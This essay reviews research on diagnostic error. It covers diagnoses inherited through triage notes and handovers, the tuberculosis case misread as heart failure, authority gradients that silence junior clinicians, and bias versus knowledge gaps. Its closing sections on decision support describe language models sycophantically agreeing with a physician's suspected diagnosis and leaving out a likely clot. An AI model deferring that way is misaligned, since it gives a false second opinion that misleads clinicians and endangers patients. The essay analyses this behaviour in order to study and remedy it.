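If the physician's script for clots lacks detail, she will use the same script again when told to think again. Pelaccia and colleagues recommend that teachers point out the findings that did not fit the trainee's diagnosis and that fitted the correct one better. They advise against telling trainees to be careful or to consider a very broad range of diagnoses.

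A decision-support tool could do this while there was still time to act. For the man in the example, it would name a clot in the lung, explain that heart failure usually swells both legs while a clot usually swells only one, and suggest measuring his calves. The physician might dismiss a clot as unlikely if the tool only named it, so she also needs a finding she can check.

A study that compared two checklists offers some support for this view. One checklist contained general questions about biased thinking, and the other listed 25 possible diagnoses for the case. Only the list of diagnoses improved accuracy significantly. But 25 diagnoses are a lot to hold in working memory, and a list does not explain how to choose between them. A tool would probably do better to offer one or two alternatives with the findings that distinguish them.

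Such a tool would need better medical knowledge than one that only prompts the physician to reconsider. If it named a finding equally common in both diseases, it would give her a false reason to change her mind. It would also have to volunteer the information, because she can't ask about a gap she doesn't know she has. A language model that replied "probably heart failure, but keep an open mind" would avoid agreeing blindly, but the physician still wouldn't know why it mattered that only one leg was swollen.

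## The view that wrong diagnoses are passed on with the patient

Some writers on patient safety think many diagnostic errors are passed from one clinician to the next. A triage nurse, a referring doctor or a colleague going off shift supplies a diagnosis, and the next clinician starts from it. The ward team that takes over the man in the example may know what one swollen calf means and still treat him for heart failure, because that is the diagnosis he arrived with.

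On this view, the handover deserves as much attention as individual physicians' thinking or knowledge. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a narrative review from an emergency department in India, notes that emergency diagnoses have to be provisional because treatment often starts before the results are back. In interviews for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician preferred to call the diagnosis a "clinical impression", and many saw it mainly as a way to get the patient treated and admitted. A ward physician who reads "pneumonia" on the admission form may take the diagnosis more seriously than the person who wrote it.

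### How the doubt gets lost

Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015), in *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*, describe a case in which clinicians passed on a wrong diagnosis over four days. The woman had lost weight and came to an emergency department with a cough and breathlessness that had worsened over two months. She spoke only Spanish, and her son, who wasn't sure what medicines she took, gave the history without an interpreter. She had diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis, but nobody had confirmed that she had ever had heart failure.

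In a preliminary reading, a trainee radiologist found the patient's chest X-ray consistent with congested blood vessels in the lungs, which heart failure can cause. A blood test for heart failure was also high. The emergency resident ordered a diuretic and handed her over to the night resident as an "elderly woman with hypertension, diabetes, and heart failure" who was having a flare-up. The emergency resident had presented a preliminary X-ray reading as a long-standing disease that was getting worse, and had left out her arthritis, which later proved to be the important part of her history.

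The night resident had six other admissions. By then the emergency resident had finished the shift and the son had left. The new problem list gave heart failure as the likely diagnosis, with no alternatives, and included the blood test and chest film as confirmation. Those findings had suggested heart failure in the first place, so the diagnosis was now stated with more certainty than in the handover, without any new evidence.

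The day team heard the same history a few hours later. They ordered a heart ultrasound, which could have tested the diagnosis, but it got lost in the cardiologist's reading queue. On the third day two junior residents noticed that the senior radiologist's report mentioned faint, scattered opacities, and suggested a lung disease. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, dismissed the idea, and they didn't raise it again.

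On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived. For three or four months her arthritis had been treated with infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system and makes tuberculosis more likely. The heart scan was normal, and a CT scan showed innumerable tiny nodules in her lungs. She had tuberculosis. By the time her physicians began to treat it, she was in intensive care and also had a large clot in her lungs. She died two weeks later.

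Mull and colleagues wrote the case up for teaching and knew how it ended. They also blame the missing interpreter, the late medication lists and the lost scan. Even a team that had not been given a diagnosis might have been slow to think of tuberculosis without knowing about the infliximab. But the emergency staff had seen the arthritis in the patient's hands on the first day, and anyone who started from that examination rather than the handover would have had a reason to ask what she took for it.

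### What a triage note does to testing

One case cannot show whether labels generally change what physicians do. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for such an effect in the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US veterans' facilities between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had a diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. A triage nurse enters the reason for the visit before the physician sees the patient. In 4.1% of visits, that reason mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). Whether or not it did, the physician could find the diagnosis in the patient's record.

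Ly and colleagues adjusted for age, pulse, oxygen level, recent cancer or surgery, earlier clots and the severity of the heart failure. They also, in effect, compared visits to the same physician.

| Adjusted result | Heart failure named at triage | Not named | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
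| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot found within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The last row shows that patients whose triage notes named heart failure were about as likely as the others to turn out to have a clot over the following month. The argument depends on this result, because if they had been less likely to have a clot, testing them less often would have been good medicine. As evidence about clots, the words in the note had a likelihood ratio close to 1, yet physicians tested for clots about a third less often when they were there. Physicians found fewer of these patients' clots in the emergency department but about as many in total, so they must have found more of them later.

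The confidence interval for the 30-day figure is wide, and the labelled patients' true risk could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower than the others' to a third higher. Ly and colleagues also had to assume that a clot keeps causing breathlessness until someone finds it. Their count leaves out clots that were never found and may include some that formed after the visit. The difference in clots found in the emergency department rests on very few patients and is much less certain than the difference in testing. Walsh-Blackmore's summary of the study for the website JournalFeed gives the number of labelled visits as 4,392. At the unadjusted rate of 0.05%, that works out at about two clots, while the other group's rate would have produced ten or eleven.

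The patients whom nurses labelled with heart failure differed from the others. Walsh-Blackmore notes that 43.6% of them had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others, and that fewer had a fast pulse (13.7% against 21.2%) or a recent cancer. Physicians therefore had some good reasons to worry less about clots in these patients. The researchers adjusted for these differences but had no data on others, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood or had one swollen leg or two. If such unmeasured differences had justified the lighter testing, though, the labelled patients should also have had fewer clots within 30 days.

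Ly and colleagues raise another possibility, which the 30-day figure doesn't help assess. A patient who is convinced that his heart trouble has returned may say so to both the nurse and the physician. The physician would then be following the patient rather than the triage note. She would still have inherited the diagnosis, but rewriting the triage form would not change what she does.

The study also does not show that triage notes cause a large share of missed clots. Even when the note did not mention heart failure, physicians found only about a fifth of the clots before the patient left the emergency department. Ly and colleagues think the notes' effect on delayed diagnosis is probably small compared with that of other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

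### Experiments with suggested diagnoses

Experiments can test the effect of a passed-on diagnosis by changing it while keeping the patient the same. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 156 Swiss medical students assessed a mannequin with a speaker in its head, through which a physician played a patient having a heart attack and answered their questions. The patient told every student that his family doctor had sent him in. Depending on the group, he added that the doctor thought it was an emergency, a heart attack or a clot in the lung, and everything else was the same.

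Of the students given no suggested diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack. Of those given the family doctor's wrong diagnosis, 27% recognised it, although they had five minutes instead of four, and 60% gave the doctor's diagnosis as their own. Physicians were less affected in a second trial, where 95% of the 44 were right without a suggestion and 65% were right with a wrong one.

The label also affected what people did. Eight of 23 physicians who had heard "clot" examined the patient's legs, compared with one of 20 who had not. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were less likely to accept the wrong label. But students who had listed these features of a heart attack in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about them, which is some evidence against the view that errors come from missing knowledge.

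Most of the physicians would probably have caught their mistake. In the group given the wrong label, 21 of 23 either made the right diagnosis or ordered the heart tracing that would have revealed it. Meyer and colleagues also stopped the physicians' trial early because an interim analysis already showed a large enough difference, and trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate effects.

Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, found no significant effect of a suggested diagnosis on accuracy. Dutch medical interns read six referral letters, two with only a complaint, two with a correct suggestion and two with an incorrect one. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with an incorrect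 one, differences that could easily be due to chance. Confidence and time didn't change significantly either. The interns did consider fewer diagnoses when the letter suggested one, an average of about 1.4 to 1.5 compared with 1.85, with little difference between correct and incorrect suggestions.

The letters contained all the information the interns would get. In Meyer's simulation, participants found out only what they asked about, so a wrong label could keep them from learning that the pain spread. This may be why the results differ. Staal's study may also have been too small, since accuracy varied widely from case to case, and interns did best with the wrong suggestion when the patient had a skin infection of the leg.

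Doctors sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis even when they have complete information. In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 24 residents read six written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis that they could accept or reject. On average, they accepted 2.21 of the three correct suggestions but rejected only 1.42 of the three wrong ones.

In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), the same group tested whether a run of good suggestions makes people less critical. Thirty-eight residents had 75 seconds for each of eight cases. Half saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The order made no significant difference. Residents in both halves again found it harder to reject wrong suggestions than to accept correct ones. They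 accepted about 41% of the wrong suggestions according to the paper's scores, but 52% according to its text. Four cases may be too few to build trust, so the result is weak evidence about a ward physician who has relied on the same emergency department for years.

Few experiments have tested handovers directly. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 34 South African doctors took over a simulated patient under anaesthetic, whose breathing tube then became blocked with mucus. The written handover described the patient either as previously healthy or as having poorly controlled asthma, which can also make a patient hard to ventilate. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the doctors had only 240 seconds before the patient's heart stopped, so at least half of each group seem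 to have run out of time. The task was therefore probably too hard to show an effect of the handover.

A handover can mislead even if it contains no diagnosis. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency physicians and senior residents one of two descriptions of a patient with a probable lung clot. One opened with the patient's recent surgery and used words that physicians associate with clots, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same facts through the text and wrote "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110. The version affected whether physicians named a clot among their three most likely diagnoses, and those who named it were more likely to rank it highest if they had read the first description. A second case was uninformative because hardly anyone diagnosed it correctly. Ly and colleagues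 suggest giving physicians the patient's symptoms and signs instead of a specific diagnosis, but this experiment gives reason to doubt that this would remove the writer's influence.

### What a label is worth

Removing labels would also remove useful information. A family doctor who writes "heart failure" may have known the patient for years and noticed things that the letter leaves out. A suggestion can also supply a disease the reader would not have thought of. In Staal's case of a twisted ovary, six of 12 interns were right when the letter suggested that diagnosis, compared with two of 12 when it suggested nothing. Context also helps with interpreting test results. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, 176 students and residents read heart tracings slightly better when they knew the patient's story, though by then they had already seen the same tracings once.

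The second experiment by van den Berge and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often suggested diagnoses must be right to do more good than harm. In a pilot, 15 similar participants diagnosed the cases without suggestions. They solved 70% of the cases that later came with a correct suggestion and 82% of those that later came with a wrong one. The residents who saw the suggestions correctly judged 80% of the correct ones and 59% of the wrong ones. On these numbers, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 23, so suggestions have to be right about 70% of the time before they help overall. The comparison is crude, because the pilot group had to write down a diagnosis while the residents had only to agree or disagree. Van den Berge and colleagues think that suggestions in practice are mostly right and that ignoring them would be unwarranted.

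Initial diagnoses may not be very reliable for some diseases. Barbara Jones and colleagues searched the records of about 2.4 million admissions through the emergency departments of 115 US veterans' hospitals and found that 36.3% of patients first diagnosed with pneumonia no longer had that diagnosis at discharge (Healio, 2024). *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* found that only 52% of emergency diagnoses of pneumonia at a German hospital were later confirmed. Heart conditions were among the most common alternative diagnoses.

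These figures also count against the idea that diagnoses simply become fixed, since they show that many teams reconsider what they receive. In the American study, the pneumonia diagnosis changed between arrival and discharge in 56.7% of cases, including those in which physicians missed the pneumonia at first (University of Utah Health, 2024). CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* adds that physicians often expressed uncertainty in their notes. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases* found that admission and discharge codes did not match for 49.2% of 5,381 children at a Chinese hospital.

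But these studies use the discharge diagnosis as the standard. If a wrong label survives until the patient goes home, it counts as correct, so the method cannot detect the errors this view is about. It also doesn't show how long revisions took. Even correcting a diagnosis may not be enough, because Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, finds that revised findings sometimes fail to reach the people who provide later care.

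### Judging from the findings

A tool could prompt the physician to think again, or explain how a clot differs from heart failure, and still go wrong because it started from the same triage note as everyone else. On this view, the tool should first judge from the findings. For the man in the example, these are his symptoms, the examination, the test results and his six years of heart failure, which are a fact about him. The tool should consider the label "worsening heart failure" only after reaching its own view, because the label is somebody's conclusion about what is wrong today.

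This takes more than deleting a line from the notes, because an order for a diuretic reveals the diagnosis as clearly as the words do. The notes also contain mainly what people thought worth looking for, so if nobody examined the man's legs, the tool has no findings about his calf. In the tuberculosis case, a program that read only the handover would have had no record of the arthritis. The tool would have to go back to test results, medication lists and the first examination, and ask for whatever was missing.

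Since most recorded diagnoses carry some useful information, the tool should then compare its own list with the diagnosis in the record. Where the two differ, the physician can ask what the nurse or the family doctor knew that isn't in the findings. The tool could also restore the missing uncertainty to the handover. Kshatri recommends passing on the main alternatives and the pending tests along with the most likely diagnosis, which for this man might read "breathless, heart failure suspected, clot not excluded, one calf swollen".

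If a language model agrees with the physician's suspicion of heart failure and she records its agreement in the chart, the ward team will see what looks like a second opinion, although both opinions may be based on the same triage note.

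## Why team members who doubt a diagnosis stay silent

When a wrong diagnosis is passed along with a patient, someone will sometimes doubt it, but the doubt helps only if that person speaks up and a colleague acts on it. The two residents who questioned the diagnosis of heart failure in the tuberculosis case had finished their first year of training two weeks earlier. The attending physician replied that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, meaning one made mainly from the symptoms and the examination, and the residents dropped the matter. When the hospital reviewed the woman's death, staff discussed the interpreter, the medication lists and the lost scan, but avoided the errors in reasoning.

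*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* calls the residents' silence "blind obedience", defined as undue deference to authority or technology. The term doesn't explain why they deferred. They may have feared the attending's reaction, trusted the attending's judgement, or decided that they had misread the film. Researchers have studied why people stay silent mostly by staging emergencies in simulated operating rooms.

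### Authority gradients

An authority gradient is a difference in status that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one. The idea comes from aviation. Some accidents happened after a co-pilot did not successfully challenge a pilot's mistake, according to APSF (2013), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. A gradient can also be too shallow, so that nobody is sure who is in command.

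Cosby and Croskerry applied the idea to medicine in *Authority Gradients in Medical Error* (2004). In *Axing the totem pole*, the anaesthetist Michael Moneypenny points out that the gradient is perceived. A consultant who thinks she is approachable may therefore still have a team that is afraid to correct her.

In a well-known British case, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy young woman, died of brain damage after her anaesthetists could not secure her airway for a routine operation. Nurses in the room knew she needed an emergency opening in the neck, but they could not or did not challenge the two consultants.

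Silence can also mislead colleagues of similar rank. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two physicians who discovered after a patient's death that they had both privately doubted he was fit for surgery. Each could have taken the other's silence for agreement, but a colleague's silence is no evidence that a plan is sound if she would have kept any doubts to herself.

### Experiments with a senior who is wrong

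Unspoken doubts don't appear in patients' charts, so researchers stage errors to study them. For *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) recruited 49 anaesthesia residents at two universities in Ontario and told them that the exercise was about teamwork. An actor played a new staff anaesthetist they could expect to work with on their next rotation. The simulated patient, a Jehovah's Witness, had explicitly refused blood, but during a crisis the actor told the resident to give it anyway.

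The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a team of actors who acted either formal and impersonal or informal and warm. They scored how strongly the resident challenged the order, using a modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale. Advocacy means stating a concern, and inquiry means asking for the other person's reasoning.

Most residents in both groups gave the blood, and the median strength of their challenges did not differ between the groups. Final-year residents typically challenged the order effectively, while second-year residents typically asked a single question or stated a concern without further discussion.

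The order may not have been as plainly wrong as the researchers intended. Dolenska (2013), in a letter from England, asked whether the patient's refusal had legal standing. She noted that a refusal must cover the specific treatment even when the patient's life is at risk, and that otherwise the doctor must act in the patient's best interests. The experiment took place in Canada, so her point may not apply directly, but a resident could have had similar doubts.

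In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) tested whether a senior doctor's manner affects how trainees challenge his decisions. They put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency in which an actor playing a consultant made clearly wrong decisions. Each trainee had four opportunities to object and was scored on their best challenge. The median score was 3.0 when the consultant was strict and excluded the trainee from decisions, and 3.5 when he was open and inclusive (p = 0.06). With so few trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the friendlier manner. But trainees in both groups generally failed to challenge the consultant effectively.

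In a simulation, resuscitation teams were more likely to follow an incorrect drug order when the actor playing their senior was rated as more hierarchical. This association is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised comparison, and the rate at which teams followed the order also differed between hospitals.

*The role of communication in the operating theatre* surveyed anaesthesiology trainees, and about 91% rejected the statement that junior staff should not question decisions made by senior staff. These trainees probably believed it was acceptable for juniors to question seniors, but people can sincerely believe this and still say nothing when a particular consultant gives a particular order.

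### Fear, trust and self-doubt

Suppose an intern notices the breathless man's swollen calf and wonders about a clot, but the attending has already diagnosed heart failure. If she is afraid, she still thinks a clot is likely but keeps quiet to protect herself. If she trusts the attending, she assumes he has seen the calf and has a good reason to discount it. If she doubts herself, she wonders whether the calf is really swollen, and she might hesitate to mention it even to another intern.

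There is good evidence that team members stay silent partly out of fear. *Facing hierarchy*, a study of residents in an obstetric simulation, notes that the residents in Sydor's experiment later described hierarchy as bad for their wellbeing, their learning and their patients' safety. One recalled a supervisor who threw away the drugs he had prepared on his first morning and did not speak to him until after lunch. Others said they phrased objections as questions so that a senior would not feel challenged.

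The researchers also compared interviews with the five residents who had challenged the order most strongly and the five who had challenged it most weakly. They had the impression that the strong challengers thought more about the patient, and the weak ones more about what might happen to themselves. But ten people are too few to establish this. The interviews also came straight after a debriefing on how to challenge authority, and the interviewer asked about hierarchy, which would have encouraged residents to explain their behaviour in terms of authority.

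Trust in the senior's judgement seems to explain silence more in some professions than in others. *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery* reports interviews about reminding surgeons of good practice. Junior surgeons held back partly because they assumed that the consultant knew more, while other staff mainly feared offending the surgeon or provoking a bad reaction. *‘More than Just a Personal Assistant’*, based on interviews with anaesthetic nurses in Australia, similarly describes nurses who adapted to anaesthetists' preferences and temperaments rather than questioning their decisions.

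Self-doubt is easiest to see in newcomers. A case published by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a medical student who saw a team skip the sterile preparation before a procedure on a child. He was surprised, but assumed that practice was different for children and told nobody. Because he had misjudged what was normal, he might have stayed silent even with a kinder surgeon.

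People cannot always explain why they stayed silent. The Human Diver's *Authority gradient*, an article on a diving-safety website, quotes results from a German simulation in which 37% of participants had no answer when asked why they had not challenged the attending. Only 12% mentioned the attending's authority. In 35% of situations, participants had noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew and decided not to mention it, but this does not explain why they made that choice. The low figure for authority is therefore weak evidence against fear as a cause, especially as people may not like to admit they were afraid.

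The experiments by Sydor and Friedman only partly separate these reasons. Each changed how friendly the team or the consultant was, which should mainly affect fear. Neither found a clear effect, but fear may still be important, because a pleasant half-hour may not offset years of experience with other seniors. In Sydor's experiment, the residents also expected to meet the same person again at work. Final-year residents challenged the consultant more strongly, which fits all three explanations, since they had more standing, more knowledge and less reason to think that the consultant knew better.

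A better test would record what the junior privately thinks before and after the attending gives an opinion. If she still suspects a clot but does not mention it, fear is the more likely explanation. If her private estimate drops, she has given weight to the attending's opinion or lost confidence in her own. Researchers could then vary the attending's expertise while keeping his power over her the same, which would help separate trust from self-doubt.

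### Training people to speak up

The best-known technique is the two-challenge rule, which also comes from aviation. As APSF describes it, a team member raises a concern twice, more forcefully the second time. If the other person still doesn't respond to it, the team member takes control or calls someone more senior. Because the rule sets in advance when to stop deferring, the team member doesn't have to decide during an emergency whether speaking up or stepping in is rude.

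In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) describe using simulation to teach American anaesthesia trainees this rule about when to speak up. They listed barriers to speaking up, including fear of retribution, fear of being wrong and concern for an ongoing relationship. The rule could help with all of these, but a trainee who follows it still won't know whether she is right.

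Later training has had mixed results. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents given only general teamwork training. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) suggests that repeated practice in simulation helps beginners too. Neither study shows that the trainees went on to challenge real supervisors, who can remember being challenged.

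The clearest failure involved fully qualified specialists. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. The workshop covered the reasons for speaking up, ways to phrase a concern and a set pattern to follow, and it included role-play.

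The trial's registration record, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, describes the three events in the simulation. A surgeon fell asleep during the operation, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anaesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for air in the patient's veins. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how participants responded to any of them.

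With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that a single workshop is not enough, and that the problem is not limited to trainees who depend on a supervisor. In the discussion afterwards, the five obstacles that participants, who had finished their training, mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Participants named familiarity with the other person both as an obstacle and as something that helped.

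Training the junior also doesn't change how the senior responds. The attending in the tuberculosis case might have dismissed a second challenge too, but under the two-challenge rule the residents would then have asked a lung specialist to look at the case. Somebody might then have asked about the woman's arthritis drugs a day sooner, though nobody can know whether she would have lived.

### From the operating room to a diagnosis

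Most of these experiments concern a treatment or a procedure, so applying them to diagnosis requires inference. In the transfusion simulation, the resident knew that the patient had refused the blood about to be given. Someone who doubts a diagnosis usually has less evidence. The intern who noticed the swollen calf has only that finding and a suspicion, and the attending may well be right. Self-doubt and trust should therefore matter more on the ward than in the simulations, and training in how to phrase an objection should help less.

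But she has more time to measure both calves, look up the chest film or ask a colleague before she says anything, and asking for a scan is less confrontational than refusing an order. A hospital could make it easier to raise doubts by having the most junior person give her opinion first, before she hears the attending's.

### A silent junior and an agreeable model

Suppose the physician tells a language model she suspects heart failure, and the model agrees without mentioning a clot. It would have listed a clot as a serious possibility if she had given it the same findings without her suspicion. The result for her is much the same as if the intern had noticed the calf and kept quiet.

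The comparison fails most clearly on fear, because a model has no career to protect and does not have to work with the physician next month. But its training may have rewarded agreement, and something similar can happen to residents. Senior physicians are usually right, so a resident who goes along with them usually avoids an argument and sees no harm result. However, a resident can also choose to say nothing because they foresee an angry reaction, while training can make a model more likely to agree even if it foresees nothing.

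Trust has a closer counterpart in language models. The physician has examined the man and may know things she did not type, so her opinion is some evidence about his illness. A model that gives it a little weight is not necessarily being sycophantic. Only tests on models can show whether they defer for this reason or to avoid contradicting the user.

It is also harder to tell whether a model "saw" the problem. A researcher can ask a resident what she noticed, although her memory may be unreliable. The researcher can give a model the same case again without the physician's diagnosis, which is impossible with a resident who remembers the first attempt. If the model mentions the clot only in the second answer, the physician's suggestion probably kept it out of the first, but this does not show that the model had identified the clot and withheld it.

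The remedies differ too, since a model doesn't need to be reassured that it is safe to object. The physician can keep her diagnosis to herself until the model has answered, and developers can stop rewarding agreement. Developers could also build in part of the two-challenge rule, so that if the physician dismisses the clot without giving a reason, the model raises it again with the finding that supports it. A hospital would have to decide whether software should be able to take the rule's last step, which is to call someone more senior.

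A model could also affect whether the intern speaks. The anaesthesiologists in the study by Raemer and colleagues said that getting a second opinion helped them raise a concern. The intern might privately ask a model about her doubt before approaching the attending. If she mentions that he has diagnosed heart failure and the model agrees too easily, she may decide that her doubt was not worth raising.

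## Do biases or knowledge gaps cause the errors?

Researchers disagree about why physicians make the initial wrong diagnosis. Croskerry and others blame mainly biased thinking, while Norman, Mamede and their colleagues blame missing knowledge. Researchers have tried to settle the question by asking experts to find biases in finished cases, deliberately misleading physicians, and testing remedies.

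### Finding biases in finished cases

If biases cause most diagnostic errors, physicians who know the common ones should be able to recognise them in an account of a case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, a web survey of 37 physicians. Each read eight accounts of how a patient was diagnosed and chose the biases they thought were present from a list. The ending implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

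The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had probably thought about diagnostic error more than most. Zwaan and colleagues gave them ambiguous cases, and the physicians might have agreed more about clearer ones. Some of the disagreement may also have been about what to call a bias, since the biases overlap.

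Still, the result undermines the best-known counts of what causes diagnostic errors. Graber's reviewers knew how their cases had ended, so they probably saw more biases than they would have if the same reasoning had ended well. And if experts cannot agree on whether a physician was anchored, they are unlikely to be good at judging whether an error came from anchoring or from missing knowledge. We can therefore learn little from the 3% figure for missing knowledge. But the survey doesn't show that biases are rare either, because a physician can be biased in ways that leave no trace in the chart.

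### Misleading physicians on purpose

An experiment avoids the problem of hindsight because the researchers decide in advance who gets the misleading information. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues asked 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam to judge the diagnoses given for six cases. The residents then diagnosed eight new cases from their first impressions. Four of these looked like cases they had just seen but had different causes.

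The 18 second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They gave the earlier case's diagnosis more often when they had seen that case (1.44 times on average) than when they had not (0.72), which is consistent with availability bias. But the 18 first-year residents did better on the look-alike cases, averaging 2.03 against 1.42 on the others. Across all 36 residents, the earlier cases had no significant effect.

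Neither view predicts this result. If knowledge protects against bias, the second-year residents should have resisted it better, and if everyone is prone to bias, the first-years should have shown it too. Perhaps the second-years had seen enough patients to recognise a pattern quickly but not enough to notice when a case didn't fit it. Both differences could also be due to chance, since the groups were small and the differences only just reached statistical significance.

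Later attempts to create the same bias have had mixed results. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study, they averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. But in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) used Mamede's method with 117 Dutch and American residents and found no significant bias.

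Sherbino, Norman and four colleagues found that what participants had seen beforehand affected medical students but not residents or senior physicians. Expertise may remove the bias, or the cases may have been too easy to mislead the residents and senior physicians, who got 98% of them right.

Together, the experiments show that a recent case can cause a diagnostic error, but not reliably. The later trial in which Mamede and colleagues taught residents to tell look-alike diseases apart suggests one reason is that the effect depends on what the physician knows.

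### A distracting detail, early or late

Al Essa and colleagues put the misleading information in the case, so their experiment is more like reading a triage note than remembering an earlier patient. Each of their 58 students diagnosed four cases without a distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded the time spent on each.

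| | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the distracting finding (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |
| Seconds per word, history | 0.483 | 0.434 | 0.474 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.486 | 0.410 | 0.466 |
| Seconds per word, laboratory results | 0.538 | 0.480 | 0.449 |

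For the man with cirrhosis and an old prostate cancer, a matching error would be to say that the cancer had come back. Such errors more than doubled when the case contained a distracting finding, so the students were not just confused by extra text. Neither accuracy nor the number of matching errors differed significantly between early and late placement of the finding.

Reading time is the main evidence that the position of the distracting finding mattered. Compared with cases that had no such finding, students read significantly faster when it came early but not when it came late. The extra sentence alone could lower the seconds per word in the history, but students also read the physical examination faster, and that section presumably had no extra text.

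This evidence has gaps. Al Essa and colleagues compared reading times for each position with those for no distraction, but they did not report a direct test between the early and late positions, and the two averages are close. They also did not report whether the students who sped up on a case were the ones who got it wrong, which we would expect if cutting their reading short caused the error. The instruction to work fast may also have exaggerated the effect.

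Most of the errors in the table also seem to have had little to do with the distraction. Even without it, students lost 73% of the available marks, mostly through errors unrelated to the distracting finding. With the distraction at the beginning, they lost 89%, so it accounts for less than a fifth of the marks lost in that condition. The students were in a preclinical year, so lack of knowledge probably explains much of the rest. The distraction's share would be different for experienced physicians, or with easier cases or a more tempting distraction.

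Al Essa and colleagues think that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to bias. They cite their group's earlier experiments, including one on anchoring, *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* (Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues, 2024). But Al Essa and colleagues did not measure what their 58 students knew, so the new experiment cannot test that explanation.

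### Would a perfect reasoner make the same mistake?

*The stories the data can tell* (Norman, August 2026), a commentary on the experiment, questions whether the students were biased at all. It points out that the distracting finding is special only to the researchers, while to a student it is one more fact about the patient. A man who has had prostate cancer is more likely to have it now than a man who never did, so a student is right to raise her estimate of it.

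Norman imagines giving the cases to a program that applies Bayes' rule to the correct base rates and probabilities. Including the distracting finding would raise the program's probability for the wrong diagnosis, just as it led students to choose that diagnosis more often. He says he used AI to model such a program on the cirrhosis case, and that this confirmed his point. He accepts that the program would give the same answer whether the finding came early or late, while the students' answers varied with the timing, but he considers that variation small.

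This is a good objection, because the drop in accuracy does not by itself show a bias. Amoretti and Lalumera define cognitive biases as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning, so a researcher has to know where optimal reasoning would have led to identify one. Al Essa and colleagues did not establish that for their cases.

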